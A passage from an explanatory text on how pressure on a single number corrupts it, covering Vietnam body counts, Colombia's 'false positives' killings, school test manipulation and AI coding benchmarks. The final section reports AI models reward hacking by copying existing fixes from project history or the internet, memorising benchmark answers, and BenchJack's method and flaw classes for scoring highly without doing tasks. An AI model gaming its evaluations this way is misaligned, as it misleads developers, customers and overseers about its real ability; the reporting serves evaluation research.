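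MACV also missed many of the new arrivals from the North. It put the number of men in North Vietnamese units in the South at 55,744 on 31 January 1968, as communist forces were launching the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501, which meant the first estimate had missed two-fifths of the men.

Even if MACV had counted every dead soldier and every replacement correctly, it would still have had to predict what the enemy would do next. If the enemy in the example really were losing 9,000 men a month and adding 8,000, its leaders could avoid battle for a while. If that reduced losses to 5,000 a month, their army would grow by 3,000 a month, even though MACV had correctly counted it as shrinking the month before.

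The communists could choose whether to fight. One Army report found that they had started 88% of the fighting against American forces, nearly half of it by ambush. The Systems Analysis office concluded that they lost large numbers of men only when they decided to stand and fight, and that they kept their losses at a level they could sustain. MACV's estimate of enemy strength rose by 52,000 between January and August 1966, even though American forces were seeking battle. Better intelligence may account for some of that rise, but the estimate gave no evidence that enemy forces were shrinking.

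The Americans also misjudged how much their opponents would endure. William DePuy, a division commander who favoured attrition, admitted decades later that the generals had not understood how determined the North Vietnamese leaders were or how many deaths they would accept. General Bruce Palmer added that the Army had misunderstood how long Americans at home would support the war. The United States had many more men it could have sent, but there was a limit to how many it would send. In February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000 by the end of the year. Johnson raised it to 537,000.

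Killing enemy soldiers had some military value. The fighting of early 1968 seriously weakened the communist forces, and the South Vietnamese government gained control of much more of the countryside over the next two years. But North Vietnam kept fighting and won the war in 1975. Even with a perfect body count, MACV would have known only how many men the communists had lost, not how many more they were prepared to lose.

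### Colombia's false positives

In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians to add them to the count of combat deaths. Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 and promised to defeat the left-wing guerrilla groups, the largest of which was the FARC. The government strengthened the army and pressed it for results, which commanders measured largely by combat deaths. Soldiers who reported kills could earn leave, medals and a better chance of promotion.

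Money was also available under Directive 29, a secret directive that the defence ministry issued in November 2005. It set rewards for capturing or killing members of illegal armed groups and for information that led to either. Payments started at 3.8 million pesos, then about $1,700, for the lowest rank of fighter and rose to billions of pesos for top leaders. The rewards were meant for informants, but soldiers could share the money with a civilian accomplice who supplied a victim and posed as the source of the intelligence.

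In a typical case, a recruiter offered a poor young man work in another region and delivered him to soldiers. The soldiers shot him, put a weapon beside the body and often dressed him as a guerrilla, then reported a death in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The best-known cases came to light in 2008, when families from Soacha, a poor town next to Bogotá, learned that the army had reported their missing sons as guerrillas killed in combat hundreds of kilometres away. Comparing the number of bodies with the number of weapons had raised suspicions about Speedy Express, but it might have found nothing wrong here because the soldiers planted weapons.

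In *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether the rewards helped cause the killings. The whole army came under pressure at roughly the same time, so they looked for places where that pressure would matter more. They compared municipalities with brigades under colonels to those with brigades under generals, because a colonel hoping to become a general had more to gain from a high count. They also compared municipalities with stronger and weaker courts, since a soldier risks less where judges are unlikely to punish him. For each kind of municipality, they measured how the number of false positives changed after the government strengthened the incentives.

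False positives increased more where colonels commanded a larger share of the local brigades, and also where courts were weaker. Both results fit the model of effort and manipulation, since higher counts could help a colonel's career and weaker courts made punishment less likely. The economists found no sign that the stronger incentives had made these areas more secure.

Their method controls for any lasting difference between municipalities, such as one having always been more violent. It cannot completely rule out that the army sent colonels to places where killings would have risen anyway. It also does not give the total number of killings that the incentives caused, because it compares places with each other, and brigades led by generals faced the incentives too. But a few unusually cruel soldiers cannot easily explain the link between the murders and the combination of career pressure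 and weak courts.

Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator who visited Colombia in 2009, also rejected the claim that a few rogue soldiers were responsible. He thought that significant parts of the army had carried out the killings more or less systematically, though he found no evidence that they were official government policy. The incentives could have produced such a pattern without an order from the president. The incentives do not excuse the people who organised the murders, and many soldiers under the same incentives killed no civilians.

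In February 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, announced that at least 6,402 victims had died between 2002 and 2008. The public prosecutor's office had identified only 2,248 for the longer period from 1988 to 2014. The tribunal reached its figure by comparing the prosecutors' records with those of other state bodies and human rights organisations. Deaths that none of these sources recorded are missing from the count, so the true number may be higher.

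The tribunal issued its first sentences for these crimes in September 2025, against 12 former members of the La Popa battalion in northern Colombia. It held them responsible for 135 killings between 2002 and 2005 and gave them up to eight years of restorative work, such as building memorials, with restrictions on their freedom. They avoided prison because they had admitted their part and told the tribunal what they knew. Defendants who deny responsibility and are convicted at trial can receive up to 20 years in prison.

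The ministry had begun to change the incentives before the Soacha scandal broke, telling the army in 2007 to value captures and desertions above deaths. In October 2008 Uribe dismissed 27 officers, three of them generals. The number of reported killings fell sharply, but the order and the dismissals came so close together that it is difficult to separate the effect of the new priorities from that of the fear of punishment.

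In May 2019 the New York Times reported that the army's new commander had told his officers to double the number of guerrillas and criminals they killed, captured or persuaded to surrender. Officers had to sign pledges, and the instructions allowed them to launch attacks with less certainty about their targets. Some officers told the newspaper they feared a return to the murders of the 2000s. The army revised its instructions after the report.

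## Working to a pass mark in schools

Governments often judge schools by a pass rate, the share of pupils who score at or above a fixed mark. The rate changes only when a pupil crosses the mark. If the mark is 60, the rate stays the same when a pupil improves from 30 to 50 or slips from 95 to 65. A school under pressure to raise its pass rate therefore has a reason to concentrate on pupils just below the mark and neglect the others, which is called the threshold effect. The table shows an invented class of ten with a pass mark of 60.

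| Pupils | Score last year | Score this year |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong pupils | 85 each | 80 each |
| Four just below the mark | 57 each | 61 each |
| Three weak pupils | 35 each | 28 each |
| Class average | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 70% |

The pass rate more than doubles, even though the average falls by two points and six of the ten pupils do worse. If an hour of extra help raises a pupil's score by one point, the teacher needs 12 hours to bring all four borderline pupils up to the pass mark, but 25 hours to bring one weak pupil up to it.

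Campbell believed that pressure spoils both school tests and the teaching they measure. But in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, he still thought the tests could be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". How much of that value they lose under pressure depends on how schools raise the scores, which can range from teaching some pupils better to rewriting their answers.

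### Extra help for pupils near the mark

Chicago's public schools twice came under pressure to raise pass rates. In 1996 the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon after it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act required schools to bring more pupils up to a "proficient" mark set by each state.

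*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with earlier pupils who had similar starting scores. Both reforms produced noticeable gains in reading and mathematics for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils, roughly the bottom fifth, gained little or nothing.

The results suggest that teachers gave more attention to whichever pupils were near the current required standard, which differed between grades and years. This variation counts against the explanation that middle-ranking pupils simply benefit more from whatever schools do under pressure. Raising a pass mark to demand more of schools therefore leaves the weakest pupils further from it and gives teachers less reason to help them.

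In 2005, the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described how this worked in a Texas primary school she had studied. Teachers divided pupils into those who were safe, those on the "bubble" just below the pass mark and those with little hope of passing, and gave most of the extra help to the bubble group. A study of one school cannot show how common the practice was, but her findings match the pattern in Chicago's scores.

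The borderline pupils in these cases did learn something, so their higher scores were at least partly real. The pass rate was misleading because people took it as evidence about the whole school.

### Teaching the particular test

A test contains a small sample of the questions that examiners could ask about a subject. Teachers who know which kinds usually come up can drill pupils in those and skip the rest, just as they may neglect untested subjects. Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect better knowledge. The simplest way to look for it is to give the same pupils a different test of the same material.

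Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues did this in a large urban school district, which they agreed not to name, and reported the results in 1991. The district had used one commercial test for several years and then replaced it with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders' average mathematics score dropped by about half a school year. It recovered over the next three years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, whose pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils were scoring on the new one.

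If the new test had simply been harder, the later pupils should have done better on the old one. They did worse, so teachers had probably stopped preparing pupils for the old test and learned to prepare them for the new one. Anyone who saw only the official scores would have mistaken the district's recovery for three years of progress.

Koretz and Sheila Barron made a similar comparison in Kentucky, where the state rewarded and penalised schools according to their results. They compared scores on the state test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, a federal test that a sample of pupils takes without consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics scores rose about four times as much on the state test as on NAEP. Pupils had no more reason to try hard on NAEP in 1992 than in 1996, so a lack of effort cannot easily explain the difference.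 Perhaps a quarter of the improvement Kentucky reported carried over to NAEP, which is still a real gain.

Reusing a test makes this easier. Chicago rotated three versions of its test between 1993 and 2000, and officials admitted that some teachers broke the rules by keeping copies each year. AI benchmarks have a related problem, called contamination, when their questions appear in a system's training data.

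### Keeping weak pupils out of the test

A school can also raise its pass rate by reducing the number of weak pupils who count towards it. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler (2006) found that after Florida introduced a high-stakes test, schools in six counties became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which took them out of the results. Brian Jacob (2005) found that Chicago schools responded to the 1996 reforms by placing more pupils in special education and making more repeat a year before the tests that counted. Pupils' needs are unlikely to have increased just when the stakes did, though some of these pupils may have needed the extra support or time.

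Administrators in El Paso, Texas, went much further by manipulating which pupils took the tests. Federal ratings depended on tenth-grade tests, so officials held some weak pupils back in ninth grade, moved others straight to eleventh and pushed some out of school. At one high school, 381 pupils started ninth grade in 2007, but the following year's tenth grade had only 170. The superintendent, Lorenzo García, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012 over this scheme and an unrelated contract, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An auditor could not have discovered the scheme by checking how the tests were marked, and would have needed the enrolment records.

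### Altered answers in Chicago

Chicago's tests were multiple choice, and staff handled the answer sheets before sending them off for scoring. They were supposed to erase stray pencil marks and darken faint answers, which gave them a chance to change wrong answers too. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs of such changes in the answers pupils in grades three to seven gave to every question between 1993 and 2000. Their data covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once per year.

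They used two indicators. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small gain, or a fall, when the same pupils took the next year's test. A good teacher can also produce a large rise, but her pupils should keep most of what they learned. The other indicator combined four kinds of suspicious answer pattern:

- an unlikely block of identical answers from several pupils
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
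- answers that agreed closely on some questions but not on others
- correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed easy ones

In one class, over half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive difficult questions near the end of the test. The class's average score rose by 1.7 school years, compared with a normal gain of 0.9, and fell the following year. The pupils who did not share these answers made ordinary progress.

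Some honest classes will show both signs by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many and subtracted them. In its simplest form, their calculation is

cheating classes = B − N × S × A

Here N is the number of classes and B is the number that show both signs. S is the share of honest classes with a suspicious rise and fall in scores, and A is the share with suspicious answers. If S and A are both 5%, about 2.5 of every 1,000 honest classes should show both signs. If 15 of 1,000 classes do, around 12 of them probably cheated, but the calculation doesn't identify them. The economists didn't know which classes were honest, so they estimated each share from classes that ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles on the other indicator, where they expected little cheating.

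They concluded that teachers or administrators seriously cheated in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% with different cut-offs for suspicion. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. When they altered real answers themselves, it missed many moderate cases. For example, changing six answers for half the class went undetected nearly half the time if done crudely, and more often if done cleverly. They therefore regard the estimate as a minimum. The method could also wrongly flag an exceptional teacher, particularly one whose pupils gained more than two school years in one, so it is better suited to choosing classes for a retest than to punishing anyone.

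NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* also summarises a companion paper that tested the method. In 2002 the Chicago school authorities retested more than 100 classes under close supervision. Scores in the classes the method had picked out fell by about a school year on average, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns largely kept their gains.

The pass marks also affected where teachers cheated and which pupils they helped. After the 1996 reforms, cheating increased in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones, which were at little risk of missing the marks. For a class moderately below average, the threat of probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Teachers who cheated had previously tended to help stronger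 pupils. They shifted towards weaker ones once the reforms gave those pupils a mark to reach, though they seem to have passed over the very weakest.

These changes were large compared with the original rate of cheating but had little effect on Chicago's overall results. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each additional case of cheating raised a class's scores by two school years, the citywide average would rise by only about a hundredth of a school year. Cheating made some classes look far better than they were, but it cannot explain the citywide rise in scores.

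### New York's missing scores of 64

New York's high schools had a different weakness. Teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school. To graduate, pupils had to pass state exams called Regents in five core subjects. A score of 65 in each earned a Regents diploma, and for several years 55 was enough for a lesser one. The exams included essays and other written answers, so a sympathetic teacher could often award the extra point a pupil needed to pass without changing the pupil's answers.

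*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, examines 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. Too few pupils scored just below 55 and 65, and too many scored at or just above those marks, a pattern economists call bunching at a cutoff. Pupils' knowledge varies gradually, so the number of pupils at each score should too. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history.

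To estimate how many scores teachers had raised, the economists drew a smooth curve through the parts of the distribution away from both marks and used it to predict the rest. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 scores from 60 to 64 but there are only 560, 440 are missing, and there should be about 440 more than predicted at or just above 65. In the real data, the two figures roughly matched, and the economists averaged them. They concluded that teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all core exams.

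Teachers could have raised these scores innocently, by correcting real mistakes in a second marking. Schools had to mark mathematics and science exams again if they scored between 60 and 64, and many headteachers applied the same rule between 50 and 54. But rechecking only the near failures corrects only the mistakes that hurt pupils, much as the police commander corrected only the duplicates in his robbery count. Teachers also stopped raising scores once pupils had passed. In mathematics and science, where they could add single points, nearly all the extra scores were at exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more essay point usually added four points to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67, so the extra scores were spread over a wider range.

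In 2011 New York State banned schools from re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. The next year New York City had teachers from other schools mark the exams at central sites, and the bunching of scores around the pass mark of 65 disappeared. The city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, had never shown this bunching. Because the pass mark still mattered to pupils after the manipulation stopped, the reforms are strong evidence that local marking had allowed it.

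Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers were trying to protect themselves or their schools. Teachers had raised an even larger share of near-failing scores, 60%, in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems began to judge schools by their results. Schools with a city grade of D or F manipulated 43% of near failures, about the same share as schools with an A or B. In a randomised experiment, schools whose staff were offered bonuses based partly on exam results manipulated slightly fewer scores than schools without the offer. The economists suggest that teachers acted mainly out of kindness to pupils who were about to fail.

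The results were still corrupted, since the pupils gained from passing. Teachers raised about a quarter of near-failing scores at some schools and more than half at others. The rate in a subject tended to persist when the same teachers stayed and to change when they left, so two pupils with equally good papers could have different chances of a diploma depending on who marked them.

The manipulation helped some pupils and harmed others. Dee and colleagues estimate that raising a score above the pass mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about ten percentage points, probably because pupils who should have failed went on without relearning the basics. The extra mark might have helped a pupil close to dropping out, but one who could have gone on to advanced mathematics might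 have been better off repeating algebra. The estimates cover only the direct effect on these pupils, not whether diplomas became less useful to employers because some holders had not really passed.

### Moving the pass mark

In the class at the start of this section, lowering the pass mark from 60 to 57 would have raised the pass rate from 30% to 70% without any more teaching. American states choose their own marks for proficiency, and several have recently changed them.

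Wisconsin introduced new marks and new names for its levels of achievement in 2024. The share of pupils reaching the expected level in reading rose from about 39% to 48%, and the state education department warned against comparing the two years. Oklahoma also lowered its marks in 2024, and the share of third-grade pupils it counted as proficient in reading rose from about 29% to 51%. It did not at first tell the public about the change when it released the results, and in 2025 a state commission voted to restore the tougher marks. Fourth-grade reading scores on the national NAEP test did not change significantly in either state between 2022 and 2024, so the jumps in the official rates almost certainly came from the new marks.

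Lowering a pass mark can improve it. Illinois lowered its marks in 2025, and its proficiency rate in English rose by more than ten percentage points. Officials argued that the old marks had been among the hardest in the country and had labelled as failing many pupils who were on course to succeed at college. If they are right, the new rate describes pupils more accurately, but the rise does not show that pupils read better than the year before. Illinois could have avoided the confusion by applying the new marks to the previous year's scores and publishing both rates.

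Some of the changes make the tests harder to pass. Virginia's standard for proficiency had long been much lower than NAEP's, and in 2025 the state's board of education voted to raise its pass marks in stages. This will probably reduce pass rates even if teaching improves, and it may shift attention to a different group of pupils, as the changes in Chicago's standards seem to have done.

Other states are keeping their tests but removing the consequence for pupils. Massachusetts voters decided in November 2024 that pupils no longer had to pass the state exams to graduate, and New York plans to drop its Regents requirement in the 2027–28 school year. This should reduce the temptation to add a point to a pupil's score so that the pupil passes. Schools will still have reason to care about the results in states that use them to rate schools.

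### Lasting gains and lasting harm in Texas

Higher scores on a high-stakes test might reflect only drilling, so the best evidence of real learning is what happens to pupils years later. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues used state education and earnings records to follow pupils from Texas high schools of the late 1990s into their mid-twenties.

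Texas rated each school mainly by the share of its pupils who passed the tenth-grade exams, both overall and within ethnic and low-income groups. The pass rate needed to avoid the bottom rating, Low-Performing, rose from 25% to 50% over the second half of the decade. The rate needed for the second-best rating, Recognized, rose from 70% to 80%. Because the requirements kept rising, the same school could be safe one year and at risk the next. The researchers used pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds to predict how close each year group would bring its school to a different rating. They then compared year groups at the same school from years when it faced different amounts of pressure.

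Pupils at schools that risked the Low-Performing rating scored higher on the exams. They were also more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Drilling for a test at 16 would be unlikely to produce those results by itself. The pupils also took more mathematics courses, which suggests that the schools had added real teaching.

Pressure to reach the Recognized rating had no overall benefit, and it considerably harmed pupils with low earlier scores, who were less likely to complete college and earned less at 25. Schools under this pressure put more of their low-scoring pupils into special education, which exempted them from the exams that counted toward the rating.

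The two groups of schools gave the same exams, so the difference must lie in their circumstances. One likely reason is the number of pupils a school would have to exempt. Take a school of 100 pupils in which 25 pass and the requirement is 30%. It needs five more passes, or it can exempt 17 of the pupils who fail. A school of the same size in which 75 pass and the requirement is 80% also needs five more passes, but it can exempt just seven instead. Finding an excuse to exempt 17 pupils would be much harder than finding one for seven. A school where most pupils are failing also has many who would benefit from better basic teaching.

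This arithmetic does not prove why the schools acted as they did. Schools threatened with the worst rating also had more to lose, and Texas may have given them more help. But schools chose to exempt pupils, and the state's rules allowed it. Texas could have stopped exemptions from raising a school's rating by keeping exempted pupils in the denominator.

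## AI benchmarks that count solved tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure. When AI companies announce a new system, they usually publish its pass rate, the share of tasks it solved. Customers compare pass rates when choosing a system, and investors and governments use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing, so a company can gain a lot from a few extra percentage points.

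SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI system can repair software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. Each task is based on a fault that a user reported and a programmer fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The system receives the report and the project's code from before the fix. It works in a container, a separate environment where it can read files, change code and run programs. It is not supposed to see the programmer's fix or the tests that will decide its score. A script then runs two groups of tests on the submitted code. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group passes on the original code and should still pass, which helps catch repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the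 pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

The number of tasks counted as solved is C = rN + F, where N is the number of tasks the system repairs properly, r is the share of those repairs that the tests accept, and F is the number of tasks that pass without a proper repair. Suppose a system properly repairs 400 of 500 tasks, but the tests wrongly reject 40 of these repairs and accept incomplete or copied repairs on 30 other tasks. The published pass rate is then 78%, which is close to the true 80% only because the two errors nearly cancel.

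Badly written tests are simply mistakes, and they can lower a score as easily as raise it. A score can also differ from a system's real ability because developers train on the answers or choose which results to publish, or because the system passes without doing the task.

### Faulty tests

The original SWE-bench contained many faulty tasks. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task, and kept 500. This set became SWE-bench Verified, which most leading developers used to report their progress. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the AI systems or by the tasks.

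OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its own models, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular detail of the original fix. One set of tests called a new function by a name that was not in the fault report, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the task description. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three, because the programmer had fixed all three at once. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

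The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tasks with unfair tests are much more likely to be in that group. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362. Some of those may have the opposite fault, tests so lax that a bad repair passes, which an audit of tasks that a model fails is unlikely to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

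A system that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, so by early 2026 the best systems had little room left for honest improvement. Under the model of effort and manipulation, further pressure at this point mainly produces manipulation.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder and more varied test, with code that AI systems had not yet seen. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, about five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

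For this audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, their tests and AI systems' attempts at them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their reports judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The filter covered the whole benchmark, so 30% is a fairer estimate for SWE-bench Pro than 59.4% would be for SWE-bench Verified. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share may be higher. The estimate is also weak evidence about benchmarks that people built in other ways.

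Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions, which tend to lower scores. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named inadequate checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. If the other broken tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best system scored 80.3%, so either some of these tasks were not as bad as the reviewers thought, perhaps because a system could guess the missing detail, or the system had got answers from somewhere else.

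### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench is prone to contamination because its tasks and solutions come from public projects, and developers train their systems on enormous amounts of public code. A developer can therefore train a system on the answers without meaning to. A company that benefits from a high score also has little reason to search its training data for the answers and remove them.

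OpenAI first noticed the problem in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, and the conclusion that the hidden tests would check for it.

To test how much of SWE-bench Verified AI models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them about every task: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini received only a task's identification number and replied with the fix, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed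 them in its questions, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

The experiment shows that each system had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points this added to anyone's score. OpenAI does report evidence that systems were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, which it attributes to their having information that the tests required but the task descriptions left out. For example, if a test requires a function name that the description doesn't mention, a system that remembers the original fix can pass, while a correct repair that uses another name fails. Faulty tests therefore increased the advantage that systems gained from contamination. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its criticism also covered its own model, and it has stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark. It found fewer and milder signs of contamination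 in SWE-bench Pro, where no system produced a complete fix from memory.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also test several versions of a system and publish only the best result. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that counts votes instead of solved tasks. Anyone can type in a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a system that is d points ahead of another should win a share of their contests equal to

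1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests. They found that some developers had tested many versions under false names and kept the scores private. Meta tried 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. The version with the highest score was probably also lucky in who voted, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If a company enters 20 identical versions and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score will on average be about 19 points too high.

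The researchers entered two identical copies of one system, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger system, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine systems in between. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points when a developer tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, a lead that corresponds to winning about 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model. Arena also noted that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher-scoring of two equally good versions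 benefits from that margin.

An unsigned technical note on the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. The note also says that the effect of luck disappears as people vote on the released system. If the 11 extra points came from 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would roughly halve the advantage, and 27,000 more would reduce it to about one point. The operators are probably right that luck alone would not keep a poor system at the top for long, but most people look at the score in the first days after a release.

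The programmer Willison complained that the operators had avoided the more interesting point, that companies could quietly withdraw their weaker results. By September 2025, the operators, also known as LMArena, had a policy of marking a privately tested system's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version. Developers could still test several versions, and the operators still shared those results only with the developer. The policy reduces most of the effect of luck on the released version's score, but the other versions' scores remain unpublished.

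More votes also cannot correct for a developer tuning its system to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise similar systems on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the test has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own systems on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

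### AI systems that look up the answer

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Developers often train coding systems by having them attempt many tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour led to a pass. If copying the answer leads to a pass, the training strengthens copying, even though nobody asked for it.

The AI developer Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the score of one of its models on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the staff suspected a trick. The model had learned to find the programmer's later fix in the project's full history, which was still in the containers.

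Others have found the same behaviour in finished systems. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), the coding company Cursor describes an audit of test runs in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, sometimes from the project's history and sometimes from the internet. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor blocked access to both sources. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

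These figures suggest that most of the copying was unnecessary. If 63% of the successes were copies, the system copied its answer in about 55% of all tasks and worked it out in 32%. Without access to the answers, it scored 73%. Assuming it again solved the tasks it had worked out before, it must also have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks it had copied. A few of those solutions may have come from memory. Even so, treating every copied task as one the system could not solve would have badly underestimated its ability.

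Copying also varies between systems, which makes rankings less reliable. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an audit by Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied existing fixes in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most other models had not copied any. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI systems, dropped SWE-bench Pro because of copying before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

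Some published scores avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history in its own tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions for that benchmark but warns that they may be incomplete. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from quite different conditions.

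### How much of a benchmark can a system cheat on?

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an automatic tool for finding such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The paper applies it to ten popular benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using a computer. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark scores its tasks, then looks for known kinds of flaw, and finally builds a method of getting the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The method must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a system under test.

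It reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that one trick did not work on all of them. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes:

- the AI system and the scoring program share an environment, so one can interfere with the other
- the answers are within the system's reach
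- the scoring program runs code that the system has submitted
- text in an answer can influence an AI judge's verdict
- a loose comparison accepts text that merely resembles the right answer
- the scoring rules leave out part of the task
- the scoring program trusts results that the system could have altered
- the system has more access to the computer or the internet than it needs

Many flaws affected only one task each. The high scores came mostly from a few design faults that each affected a whole benchmark, especially the first and seventh in the list.

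When the researchers had an AI agent patch the benchmarks' flaws, nearly all the original tricks stopped working. But BenchJack then looked for new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of patching and attack, the share on those four fell from as high as nearly 100% to under 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further tricks on those two, but a different attacker might. Patches did little for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where the scoring depends on an environment that the tested system can change. These benchmarks would need a new design.

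Wang and colleagues directed an AI agent to cheat and gave it a list of weaknesses to look for. Like the inspection of Washington's police records, their study shows that cheating is possible but doesn't show that it happened. Only examining the actual test runs, as Cursor did, can show whether a company's published score was dishonest.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

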